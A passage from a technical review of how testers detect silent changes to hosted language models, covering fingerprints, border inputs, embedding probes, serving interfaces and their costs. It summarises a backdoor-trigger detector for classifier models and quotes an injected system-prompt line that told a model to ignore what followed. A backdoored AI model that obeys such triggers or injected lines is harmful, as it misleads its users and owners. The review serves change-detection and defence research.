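RESF is slower per attempt. Hu and colleagues needed about 8 hours to generate 100 fingerprints for a 7-billion-parameter model on two H20s, or 288 seconds each. Their objective contains a gradient, so optimizing it requires second derivatives. RESF also needs a separate gradient for each input, but common software averages gradients over a batch, so the search has to process one fingerprint at a time. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation they hope to fix.

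If a processor rents for $2 an hour, one RESF fingerprint would cost about 32 cents and one ESF candidate would cost between 3 and 33 cents. Both are more expensive than a border input, but the cost would be negligible for an owner.

Gradients can also guide a search over tokens. Suppose $g$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the vector at one position. Replacing the current token's embedding $e_{\text{old}}$ with another token's embedding $e_{\text{new}}$ changes the objective by approximately

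$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})^\top g.$$

One backward pass thus gives a rough score for every possible replacement at every position. A 20-token prompt has about 3 million single-token replacements, too many to test individually at every step. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that RESF uses to turn its vectors into tokens, uses this formula to choose a shortlist and tests only those replacements. The formula is less reliable for tokens than for small adjustments to a vector, because replacing a token is a large change and the slope may vary across it.

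### Searching with log-probabilities

A tester without the weights can estimate a gradient by trial. If a service accepted vectors and returned log-probabilities, the tester could send a vector $x$, then send it again with one number raised by a small amount $\delta$, and calculate the slope

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{S(x + \delta e_j) - S(x)}{\delta},$$

where $S$ is any score that the tester can compute from the response and $e_j$ is a vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. This is a forward difference. The unmodified request serves for all the slopes, so a full gradient takes one request per dimension plus one, or 3,585 requests for a single vector in Qwen2.5-7B.

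A 500-step search, as long as RESF's first stage, would need about 1.8 million requests for a one-vector probe and about 36 million for a 20-vector probe like RESF's. At B3IT's cost per request, that would be about $30 and $600. The model's owner gets the same information from 500 backward passes.

Noise makes these estimates less accurate. If the score fluctuates by 0.02 between identical requests and $\delta$ is 0.01, the error in each slope is about 2.8. A larger $\delta$ reduces this error but measures the slope over a wider interval. The tester also can't use the ESF or RESF objective for $S$, because those depend on hidden states or on gradients with respect to the weights.

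A practical choice for $S$ is the difference between the top two log-probabilities. The normalising term cancels out, so this difference equals the gap between the two logits, and reducing it to zero produces a tie. A much cheaper method finds ties without log-probabilities.

### Finding a tie by halving

The following method is a derivation, not a published experimental result. Suppose the service accepts vectors but returns only text. The tester finds two vectors, $x_A$ and $x_B$, for which the model begins its answer with different tokens, A and B. The points on the line between them are

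$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_A + t\,x_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

If the logits change continuously along this line, a tie for the top logit must lie on it. To find the tie, the tester sends the midpoint at the lowest temperature. If the answer is A, the midpoint replaces the A end, and otherwise it replaces the other end. One end still gives A and the other does not, so a tie remains between them. Each halving takes one request.

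Suppose A leads by 6 at one end, B leads by 4 at the other and the gap changes evenly, so the tie is 60% of the way along. At the first midpoint, A leads by 1, so the tester keeps the half towards $x_B$. B then leads by 1.5 at 75% and by 0.25 at 62.5%. After 14 halvings, the gap varies by only 0.0006 over the remaining stretch. The search takes 16 requests, including two to establish the ends, compared with between 51 and 571 for a border input made of tokens.

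The method still works if a third token, C, wins at some midpoint. The tester treats C as "not A" and continues. The final tie will be between A and another token, possibly not B, but any tie is useful.

Rounding limits the number of useful halvings. If bfloat16 rounds the logits to steps of 0.125, the gap in the example varies by less than one step after seven halvings, so further halving gains little. Rounding in the vectors matters less because each vector has thousands of entries that round at different points along the line. If each entry passed through 100 possible values, the line would contain about 358,000 distinct vectors, enough for about 18 halvings.

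Randomness in the answers does little harm if the service allows a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, the model returns the leading token almost every time, even if its lead is small, so a misleading answer is likely only when the two tokens are already close to a tie. At a temperature of 1, the tester would need many requests per halving to know which token was ahead.

The assumption of continuity may fail in many large models because they are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny change in the input can switch a token to a different sub-network, and the logits may then jump. The top token could change from A to B without the two ever being tied. The tester would still have two almost identical inputs with different answers, but it might take a fairly large change in the model to alter either one.

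Finding the two starting vectors could also take some effort. A tester who knows the input table can use the embeddings of two ordinary prompts of equal length. If the table is secret, the tester has to guess vectors that produce different answers. No pair of token prompts would work for the first token on a model like OLMo-2-7B, which always began its answers with the same token.

The method might also work on servers that compute exactly the same logits every time, where B3IT's search fails at temperature zero, because halving needs only a point where the answer switches. The tester can store the last two vectors, one on either side of the switch, along with their answers. If the model changes enough to move the switch past either vector, that vector's answer will change.

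### A backdoor detector that runs both searches

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched over both tokens and vectors in *CSO-LLM*, using the same objective and models for both. They were looking for backdoors in language models used as classifiers, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about change detection. They assumed full access to the model and a few clean examples of its task.

The detector looks for a backdoor's trigger, a phrase that makes the model choose the wrong class when added to ordinary inputs. For each candidate phrase, it calculates the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the suspected target class, averaged over the examples. If adding a candidate to a negative film review changes the probabilities of "negative" and "positive" from 90% and 10% to 5% and 95%, this difference falls from 0.8 to −0.9. A penalty discourages the choice of words like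 "magnificent", which legitimately push the answer towards "positive".

- The token search scores about 58,000 English tokens one by one, after leaving out the other tokens in a vocabulary of over 150,000. It keeps the best 20, tries adding every token to each of them in every order, and repeats this with the best 20 results.
- The vector search starts with a vector of zeros and improves it with 200 gradient steps. It then adds a second vector and does the same.

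The token search and the vector search both stop when adding another token or vector barely improves the score. For a Qwen3-0.6B model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the vector search took 20 minutes and the token search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on one Nvidia A100 processor.

Although the token search was slow, it examined only a tiny part of its space. A vocabulary of 58,000 tokens gives about $2 \times 10^{14}$ three-token phrases. The search built phrases one token at a time and scored about 5.9 million of them per class, or roughly one in 33 million. This was usually enough. For one backdoored version of Qwen3-0.6B, the search recovered every word of the trigger "Tell me seriously" in all ten copies.

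The token search also detected slightly more backdoors. In published results totaled across eight combinations of model and data set, it detected 448 of 480 backdoored models (93%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean ones. The vector search detected 412 (86%) and wrongly flagged 10. Li and colleagues suspect that the vector search did worse because its vectors could be far from those of real tokens. This is plausible, since a vector that causes errors in a clean model but matches no phrase would look like a backdoor.

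This disadvantage might not apply to change detection. A backdoor trigger has to be a phrase that someone can type, whereas an embedding probe only has to react to changes. The difference in speed is more relevant, but it arose partly because only the vector search used gradients. A token search with gradient-based shortlists, like the one in RESF, would probably run at a speed between the two.

### One-off costs and the cost of each check

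The tester pays for the search once and for every check after that. With frequent monitoring, a probe that was expensive to find can therefore cost less overall if it needs few requests per check.

| Probe | One-off search, per probe | Requests per probe at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Border input (B3IT) | 51 to 571 requests | 3 |
| ESF fingerprint | 24 to 299 seconds on two H20s per candidate | 1 |
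| RESF fingerprint | About 288 seconds on two H20s | Up to 100 |
| Tie found by halving (derivation) | About 16 requests | 2 or 3 |

With five probes and hourly checks, ESF would use about 44,000 requests a year and B3IT about 131,000. RESF would use about 4.4 million, because it stops early only when it raises an alarm, so an unchanged model receives all 100 requests per fingerprint at each check. These figures don't account for prompt length, which is about 20 tokens for ESF and RESF fingerprints but one token for most of B3IT's prompts.

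At the laboratory rates, finding five border inputs with B3IT and collecting 50 reference samples for each takes roughly 500 to 3,100 requests, the same number as 34 to 207 checks. On the commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, this preparation cost about as much as three days of hourly checks.

A model update can require a new search, but not every alarm does. If a routing fault sends requests to the wrong servers for a day, the old probes will work again after the repair. The tester should therefore keep them until the change has lasted for some time.

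If the provider keeps the model but moves it to different servers, it makes sense to retry the old border inputs first. The 2.4-fold odds for endpoints serving the same model imply that if 3% of fresh candidates passed the test, about 7% of the old border inputs would. That would reduce the number of requests needed per border input from 100 to about 43. After a switch to a different model, the tester should start again with fresh candidates.

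After an authorised update, a model owner using ESF or RESF has to replace at least the stored answers, which only requires running the new model on each old fingerprint. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested whether fingerprints stay sensitive after an update. If they don't, the owner needs a new search for each release, which for RESF means another 8 hours per 100 fingerprints on a 7-billion-parameter model.

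A tie found by halving should be easier to repair, because a small update will often move it only a short way along the same line. If it moved by less than 1% of the line's length, the tester could send one vector on each side of the old position and halve the stretch between them nine times, for a total of 11 requests.

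## What must a service accept, and what if it accepts only text?

Finding a tie by halving requires a service that accepts vectors. ESF and RESF need only a text interface at test time, but their optimised vectors must first be converted to tokens, so the model may not receive exactly the input that the tester optimised.

### Four ways to send a prompt

| Interface | What the tester sends | What the service adds | Probes it can take |
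|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Text messages | A template, often with a system prompt | Token and converted probes |
| Raw completion | One stretch of text | Little or nothing | Token and converted probes |
| Token numbers | A list of numbers from the vocabulary | Little or nothing | Token and converted probes, with no tokenizer in between |
| Prompt embeddings | One vector per position | Depends on the endpoint | Token, converted and embedding probes |

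A customer usually can't see the text that a chat service adds, but can estimate its length from the reported number of input tokens. If a one-letter message comes to 40 tokens, the service has added nearly all of them. When choosing commercial endpoints for B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues excluded any that reported more than 10 input tokens for a single letter.

The added text matters most for optimised probes. If an owner optimises a fingerprint without the service's template, the model receives a different input from the one that was optimised, and this input may be much less sensitive. The owner should therefore optimise the fingerprint with the template in place. A hidden system prompt can also make the service's answers differ from those the owner recorded on a local copy, even if the weights are unchanged.

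Many companies also sell "embeddings" as a product, but these services take a text and return a vector that summarises it, which is useful for searching or comparing documents. For an embedding probe, the tester has to send vectors into the language model. An API with an embeddings endpoint may not support this, so a tester should look for an input field that takes vectors.

### Sending vectors to a server

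The serving program vLLM has such a field, "prompt_embeds". According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, it takes a table with one row per position and one column per embedding dimension. A 20-position probe for Qwen2.5-7B would have 20 rows and 3,584 columns. At four bytes per number, and with the text encoding that the request requires, the table would take up about 380 kilobytes, compared with roughly 100 bytes for 20 ordinary tokens. On B3IT's schedule of about 131,000 requests a year, uploads would total about 50 gigabytes a year for this probe and 2.5 gigabytes for a probe with a single vector.

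vLLM accepts vectors through two endpoints, which treat templates differently:

- The Completions endpoint adds no template. The tester has to work out the full conversation, including any system prompt and role markers, and send the embeddings for all of it.
- The Chat Completions endpoint wraps its template around the vectors, as it would around text. If the tester has already included a template, the model receives it twice.

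What the tester needs depends on the endpoint. With the Completions endpoint, the tester needs either the model's input table, to look up the template's tokens, or a recording of the whole embedded prompt. With the chat endpoint, the server embeds the template, so the tester needs only the probe's vectors. An earlier version of the vLLM documentation lists only the Completions endpoint, so chat support is the newer of the two.

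NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option in NIM, the company's packaged software for serving models. Users need, among other things, access to the model's embedding layer or a compatible embedding model. In the example, a program loads a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, looks up the embeddings for a question and sends them to the server.

The vectors don't have to come from the table. In a quick-start example for Dynamo, another serving system, NVIDIA sends ten vectors of random numbers. The only strict requirement is that each vector has the right length for the model. If a provider switched to a model with a different embedding length, the old probe would produce an error.

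Support for vectors is uneven. NIM accepts them only when it runs on vLLM, not on the alternative engines TRT-LLM and SGLang. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes a version for Amazon's own AI chips. In all of these systems, the operator has to switch the option on.

The systems also differ in how they handle a request that contains both text and vectors, which could confuse a test. vLLM returns the results for the vectors first, NIM does not allow the combination, and Dynamo ignores the text. A tester who wants to compare a text prompt with an embedding probe should send them in separate requests.

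Operators have reasons other than change detection to enable the option. NVIDIA promotes it as a way to avoid sending confidential text and to reuse embeddings a client has already computed. AWS suggests it for systems in which another model has already turned an image into vectors.

### Why operators leave the option off

According to the vLLM documentation, operators should enable embedding input only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine. Security researchers have also found more serious problems.

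GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded the vectors. A client sends them as a saved tensor from PyTorch, the software library that most language models run in. A sparse tensor stores only the non-zero numbers and their positions. PyTorch had stopped checking these positions by default, so an attacker could send a tensor with positions outside its bounds and make the server write to the wrong part of its memory. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

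According to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the first repair only turned embedding input off by default, so an attacker could still crash any server whose operator turned it back on. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a later flaw of the same kind in the chat endpoint, which vLLM's developers fixed in version 0.26.0.

These flaws came from the file format, not the vectors. An embedding probe is a full table of numbers and does not need sparse tensors, so a service could in principle avoid this type of attack by accepting plain lists of numbers. But a company that serves anonymous customers currently has little to gain from accepting embeddings, and doing so carries some risk.

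### What the service sends back

A probe's usefulness also depends on what output the tester can read. In 2025, 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that gave Chauvin and colleagues a valid response (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8 and the other providers for the top 20. A top-5 list wouldn't show a change that only swapped the sixth and seventh tokens. There doesn't seem to be a comparable count of endpoints that accept embeddings.

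Providers can also raise the cost of a test without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The log-probability test needs only one. At the prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, the new minimum would raise the yearly cost of hourly requests from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

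The first token from a reasoning model may not be visible. To get around this, Chauvin and colleagues first sent an ordinary request, then one with reasoning switched off, and then requests with reasoning budgets that doubled from 1 token to 2,048. They used the first setting that returned any text. No setting worked on the Amazon Bedrock endpoints for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which did not return the models' reasoning.

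ESF also requires the tester to split text into tokens the same way the model does, because its test checks whether the first token of an answer is in a stored set, and a text interface returns only text. Bai and colleagues assume that the tokenizer is public or that the owner provides a tool that splits text without revealing how it works.

### Who has which kind of access

| Tester | To construct probes | To run the test |
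|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Text, sometimes log-probabilities | Text, sometimes log-probabilities |
| Customer of an open model on someone else's server | Weights and gradients | Text, sometimes log-probabilities |
| Owner of a model on someone else's server | Weights and gradients | Text, or vectors if the host allows them |
| Auditor with an agreement | Whatever the agreement grants | Whatever the agreement grants |
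| Operator of an open model on their own server | Weights and gradients | Text, token numbers, vectors and logits |

Converted probes are most useful in the second and third rows, where the tester can optimise vectors but may be able to send only text. A customer of an open model can download the published weights, optimise a probe on them and send it to the host. Like the rank-based test, this might reveal a substitution the host made before the first test.

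With ESF, the trusted third party that keeps an owner's fingerprints can also choose a well-spaced set when a user asks for, say, three of them. To let it do this without access to the model, Bai and colleagues suggest that the owner calculate the distance between every pair of fingerprints in advance, which is 124,750 distances for a pool of 500.

An auditor could negotiate for embedding input, perhaps on a private endpoint, where the security risk is smaller. But the private endpoint may not run the same model as the public one. The auditor would need evidence that it does, such as matching answers to a set of token probes sent to both.

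Someone who runs their own server can use the widest range of probes but needs them least, because they can check whether the weights have changed by comparing the files. Probes still help them find changes elsewhere, such as in the serving software or hardware.

### Why the nearest token is a poor substitute

If the service takes only text, each optimised vector has to give way to a token. The obvious choice is the token with the closest embedding,

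$$\text{nearest}(x) = \arg\min_i \lVert x - e_i \rVert_2,$$

where $x$ is the optimised vector and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Closeness is a poor guide, however, because sensitivity may fall quickly in one direction and slowly in another.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the sensitivity is $S = 10 - 100a^2 - b^2$. The best vector is $(0, 0)$, with a sensitivity of 10. One token lies at $(0.3, 0)$ and another at $(0, 1)$. The first is less than a third as far from the best vector, but its sensitivity is 1, while the second token's is 9.

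Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, so most vectors have no token usefully close to them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signs of the first 18 numbers alone can form 262,144 patterns, but the model has only about 152,000 tokens. At least 110,000 patterns therefore match no token, and a nearby token would also have to be close on the vector's other 3,566 numbers.

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) studied how token embeddings are arranged in four open models, including GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For each token, it counted how many others lay within a given distance. If the embeddings lay on a smooth, gently curved surface, these counts would grow regularly as the distance increased. In all four models, the counts for many tokens did not. A search therefore can't rely on moving smoothly from an optimised vector to a token with similar effects.

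In one of their measurements, the number of tokens within a given distance of the token "#" in GPT-2 grew roughly as the 53rd power of that distance, so looking 10% further away takes in about 150 times as many tokens. At that rate, the nearest token would be only slightly closer than many others, any of which might preserve more of the probe's sensitivity. However, this measurement starts from a real token, and the distances around an optimised vector could be different.

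### Greedy coordinate gradient

RESF's second stage finds the tokens with greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to shortlist replacements. In its usual form, the search then tries some of these one at a time, calculating the real objective for each, and repeats from the best result.

The main improvement on choosing the nearest token is that the search accepts a replacement on the basis of its measured effect.

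The method is greedy because it changes one token at a time and takes the best option available, so it can get stuck. Suppose the current prompt scores 5. Replacing only the third token gives 3 and replacing only the eighth gives 4, but replacing both gives 9. A search that accepts only improvements will never find the better prompt through these two replacements.

Hu and colleagues ran their search for 200 steps, enough to change each token in a 20-token fingerprint ten times on average. Both stages together took 288 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, so each step took less than 1.5 seconds. That was probably too short to test more than a small fraction of the 3 million possible replacements, so longer searches might find better fingerprints.

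If a service accepts only text, its tokenizer may not reproduce the tokens that a search chose. For example, a search might choose the tokens "un" and "able", but the tokenizer could turn the resulting text into the single token "unable". The model would then receive a shorter input than the one the search scored. The owner can check for this by converting the tokens to text and back, and rejecting any sequence that changes. A service that accepts token numbers avoids the problem.

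### How much sensitivity conversion costs

A natural measure of the loss is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{S(\text{tokens})}{S(\text{vectors})},$$

where $S$ is the sensitivity before or after conversion. If a block of vectors has a sensitivity of 50 and the final tokens have 35, the loss is 30%. There seems to be no published measurement of this for ESF, RESF or any other change detector.

Hu and colleagues state that the second stage preserves sensitivity as well as possible, but it could still lose most of it. One converted fingerprint detected 89.4% of fully fine-tuned, poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the original vectors could have detected at most 10.6 percentage points more. With LoRA, the rate was only 42.3%, so the conversion could have lost much more sensitivity.

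The loss could even be negative. If the first stage stops well short of the best vectors, the second stage keeps optimising and could end with tokens more sensitive than the vectors it started from.

The loss from conversion would be fairly simple to measure. A researcher could run an open model and several altered copies on vLLM with embedding input enabled, then send each model both the vectors and the converted tokens. Using the same template and number of requests for both would isolate the effect of conversion.

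### How unnatural the text looks

Converted probes tend to look like gibberish, which gives them a high perplexity. The formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 100. Hu and colleagues found a perplexity of 5,729 for RESF's fingerprints and about 22 for ordinary text. At 20 tokens, a typical fingerprint is therefore about $10^{48}$ times less probable than a typical passage.

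Mixing the fingerprint with ordinary text lowers the average perplexity, partly through dilution. For example, 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,729 and 100 with a perplexity of 22 have a combined perplexity of about 55. The wrapped RESF fingerprints had a perplexity of 32, so the optimised pieces had probably become more natural as well, or the surrounding text was unusually predictable. Bai and colleagues tried the same approach with ESF and got a perplexity of 43. They describe the detection rates as comparably high but don't give them.

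Rewarding natural text directly reduces sensitivity more clearly. With this constraint, five ESF fingerprints missed 6.6% of changes, compared with 0.8% or less in the main experiments. The comparison is rough because Bai and colleagues don't specify which type of change they used for the constrained test. Using several fingerprints made up for much of the weakness of each one. A single fingerprint detected 27.6% of changes, while five together detected 93.4%, more than the 80% or so expected if each missed changes independently.

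Unnatural text matters only if the provider looks for it. Bai and colleagues argue that most cloud platforms look for harmful or private content in a model's output and don't check whether the input reads naturally. Chauvin and colleagues add that treating test queries differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. A determined provider could still evade the test. Evasion is hardly a concern for accidental changes, such as Anthropic's routing error, because nobody is trying to conceal them.

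## Which changes does each kind of probe reveal or miss?

A probe can reveal a change only in the parts of the service it passes through. The table compares text sent to a chat endpoint with token numbers and vectors sent without a template. Converted probes count as text. "Yes" means that the changed part handles the probe, but the test may still miss the change.

| What changes | Text probe | Token-number probe | Embedding probe |
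|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or template | Yes | No | No |
| Tokenizer | Only if it splits the request differently | No | No |
| Input embedding table | Only rows for tokens in the request | Only rows for tokens in the request | No, unless the model reuses the table as its output layer |
| Layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compression of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in the input table |
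| Sampling settings | Yes, unless the tester overrides them | Yes, unless the tester overrides them | Yes, unless the tester overrides them |
| Routing | If the request reaches a changed server | If the request reaches a changed server | If the request reaches a changed server |

Which changes a probe reveals depends on the endpoint as well as the type of probe. vLLM's chat endpoint puts its template around input vectors, so an embedding probe sent there would react to a new template, while a text probe sent to a raw completion endpoint might not. The tokenizer row covers only the conversion of input text into tokens, but the service also uses the tokenizer to turn every answer back into text.

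Short text probes cover little of the tokenizer and the input embedding table. If an update merges "abil" and "ity" into one token, the letter "x" still produces the same token as before. A one-letter message that is 40 tokens long with its chat template uses at most 40 of the roughly 152,000 rows in Qwen2.5-7B's table, or less than 0.03%.

Changes to sampling settings are also easy to miss. B3IT sets the temperature to its lowest value, so it can't detect that a provider has lowered the default from 1 to 0.7, although customers who never set a temperature would get different answers. The log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues may miss even more. If a service calculates log-probabilities before it applies its sampling rules, a fault like Anthropic's dropped-word bug could change the text without changing the log-probabilities.

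### Why vectors miss changes upstream

The gap in the embedding column follows from the way the model calculates its logits. Let $\phi$ stand for the weights of the layers and the output layer, $E$ for the input table and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the vectors that enter the first layer:

$$z = F(\phi, x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

With a token probe, each $x_i$ is the row of $E$ for token $t_i$. If the output layer is separate from $E$, the effect of editing the row for token $k$ is

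$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial E_k} = \sum_{i:\,t_i = k} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i},$$

which is zero if token $k$ isn't in the request. With an embedding probe, the tester supplies every $x_i$, so the derivative is zero for every row. The signal-to-noise ratio for a change that affects only $E$ is then zero at any temperature, and more requests don't help. The same goes for large changes, because $E$ doesn't appear in the calculation at all. Nor do the template and the tokenizer, which only determine the token numbers $t_i$.

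An embedding probe that skips the steps before the model's layers will miss a change entirely only when the change is confined to those steps. If a provider fine-tunes all the weights, the probe misses the new input table but can still react to the new layers. However, an embedding probe sent without a template would have missed the edits to Grok's instructions.

Some models use one embedding table for both input and output. The logit for token $k$ is then $e_k^\top r$ (plus any bias), where $e_k$ is the token's row and $r$ is the last hidden state. Adding $\Delta$ to that row shifts the logit by $\Delta^\top r$ for any input, including an embedding probe. According to the published configuration files for the five models in the ESF and RESF experiments, Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B share one table, while Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B have separate tables. Sharing makes most sense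 in small models, where the table holds a large fraction of the parameters. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it holds about 136 million, more than a quarter of the total.

Even with a shared table, an embedding probe may miss most edits to single rows. If the probe makes tokens A and B tie for the highest logit, then at low temperature an edit to another token's row has no visible effect unless it raises that token's logit to the level of the tie.

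### Diagnosing a change with two probes

A tester who can send both text and vectors can compare the results to locate a change. The following diagnosis is derived by reasoning, and no published experiment seems to have tried it.

If the text probe detects a change and the embedding probe doesn't, the likely cause is the template, the tokenizer or the input table. If sending the original token numbers also produces a changed answer, the input table is the most likely cause; otherwise, the template or tokenizer is more likely.

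When only the text probe detects a change, the evidence that the change is upstream is stronger if the embedding probe is more sensitive to changes in the layers. Suppose upstream changes and changes in the layers are equally common, and the text probe detects 90% of each. The embedding probe detects 80% of changes in the layers and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the two probes err independently, the chance that only the text probe detects a change is $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ after an upstream change and $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ after a change in the layers. The cause is therefore upstream in about 83% of such cases. If the embedding probe detected only half the changes in the layers, this would fall to 66%.

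The text alarm might also be false, or the two probes might have reached different machines. If the operator enabled embedding input on only some of its servers, a routing fault on the others would look like an upstream change.

Customers who can send only text can partly diagnose a change from the reported number of input tokens. If the count for a fixed message rises from 40 to 65 on the day of an alarm, someone has probably lengthened the system prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an audit of model providers, compared the counts from 75 OpenRouter endpoints with those expected from each model's official template. The counts differed for 44% of the endpoints.

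Nine endpoints had a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a hidden system prompt. But for five of them the surplus was a single token, which could equally be a duplicated start marker. The token count also misses any edit that keeps the number of tokens in the prompt the same.

An alarm from the embedding probe alone suggests that the layers or the output layer changed and that the text probe wasn't sensitive enough to detect it. But it can also occur when the model's behavior on text inputs hasn't changed.

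An embedding probe can detect a change that has no effect on the model's output for any token. Suppose a model's embeddings have two numbers, and its first layer multiplies them by the weights $(3, 5)$ and adds the results. A token with the embedding $(1, 2)$ gives $3 + 10 = 13$. If the provider swaps the two numbers in every embedding and swaps the weights to match, the token still gives $10 + 3 = 13$. But a stored probe vector of $(1, 0)$, which gave 3 before the swap, now gives 5. Some compression methods rotate a model's internal numbers in a similar way before rounding them, to spread out unusually large values. An embedding probe could therefore raise an alarm even if the rounding itself had almost no effect.

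An update to the software that receives the vectors could cause the same pattern. For example, some models multiply each input embedding by a constant. If the server used to do this to the tester's vectors and no longer does, the model receives a different input. Retesting with an ordinary prompt, sent both as text and as stored embeddings, can help identify the cause. If the text gives the old answer but the embeddings give a new one, the tester should suspect the input path or a rotation before suspecting that the model was retrained.

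### System prompts and tool choices

An edited system prompt may barely affect any single answer but still shift the average. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested this in *You've Changed* by having Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews with each of three system prompts. Two of the prompts had an extra line that told the model to ignore what followed, then called it either "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" or "the brightest and happiest LLM ever".

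They scored every review with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1, and compared the scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F_1(s)$ and $F_2(s)$ are the shares of reviews in two batches that score $s$ or less, the test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_s |F_1(s) - F_2(s)|.$$

With 3,000 reviews in each batch, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points is enough to reject equality at the 5% level. The test distinguished all three batches, which had average scores of 0.58 with the original prompt, 0.42 with the gloomy line and 0.48 with the cheerful one. The cheerful line also made the reviews less positive, so a tester couldn't have worked out what the line said from the direction of the shift.

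AgentProv uses a signal that hidden prompts disturb less. It tests models that can call tools, which are functions in other software such as calendars and email programs. Each probe offers several tools for the same job. For example, a probe might ask the model to schedule a team meeting and offer tools named "create_event", "schedule_meeting", "add_event" and "book_calendar_event", all with the same description. Models differ in which tool they tend to choose.

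The test sends 20 of these probes 50 times each and calculates how often the model chooses each tool. It adds up the squared differences between these frequencies and the reference model's, then applies a permutation test to the total. Wang and colleagues compared 36 open models in this way and distinguished all 630 pairs. The method also works on services that return only the tool call and discard the accompanying text, which leaves little text for a test of ordinary answers to analyze.

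They then added system messages to five models without changing the weights. The table shows how many of the five each test flagged.

| Added system message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AgentProv is an identification test, so Wang and colleagues count every flag as a false alarm. If the goal is to detect changes, however, Model Equality Testing caught 10 of the 15 additions, the rank-based test caught 8 and AgentProv caught 1. AgentProv's detection was on Gemma-3-1B, where the longer prompt changed the format of the tool calls.

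Longer instructions can affect tool choices more. When Wang and colleagues added instructions from an agent framework to six models, AgentProv flagged two, Model Equality Testing four and the rank-based test all six. With a safety policy, AgentProv flagged none and the other two tests' results stayed the same. If a text test flags a model and AgentProv doesn't, that would therefore suggest a new prompt, but compression can produce the same pattern.

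### Compression and partial substitution

Compression changes the layers, which all three kinds of probe pass through, but with ordinary text the difference is often too small to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. All 32 accuracy figures fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart.

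Asking a model about itself was no better. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling non-LLaMA models that they were LLaMA also misled many of them.

Benchmarks showed only small differences between Llama-3-70B and its 8-bit version. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the original scored 78.2% and the 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%.

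Model Equality Testing detected 8-bit versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters less than 20% of the time, usually close to its false alarm rate of 5%. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter models, but detection fell to about 5% when Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from the original models so that only 20% came from the compressed versions.

Wang and colleagues' AgentProv experiment gave similar results. The tool-choice test, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test all failed to flag the 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both text tests flagged the 4-bit versions, while the tool-choice test flagged only Llama's. The missed detections are partly due to the choice of input, since a single ESF or RESF fingerprint detected 8-bit compression more than half the time on average.

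Replacing a model for only some requests is harder to detect because the genuine model's answers dilute the difference. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv flagged the mixture if the smaller model answered at least 60% of requests, but not at 50%. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model's share had to reach 70%. With its usual 1,000 requests, AgentProv would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error, even in the worst hour.

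Dima and colleagues detected much smaller shares by collecting far more text. They combined reviews, news stories and tweets from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, then compared collections with slightly different proportions of each model's text. Using only the number of words in each text, they detected a difference of 3 percentage points in 97% of comparisons with 11,000 texts per collection. With 22,000 texts per collection, they detected a difference of 2 points in 84% of comparisons. They never detected a difference of 1 point.

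It is suspicious that the test detected nothing at 1 point, because a test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of comparisons even if nothing has changed. The paired collections probably shared most of their texts, so much of the usual random variation would have been missing. Fresh samples from a live service would give a less abrupt limit, but they would be expensive, since 11,000 texts from the newer model come to about 3 million tokens.

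### What the logits can show about the type of update

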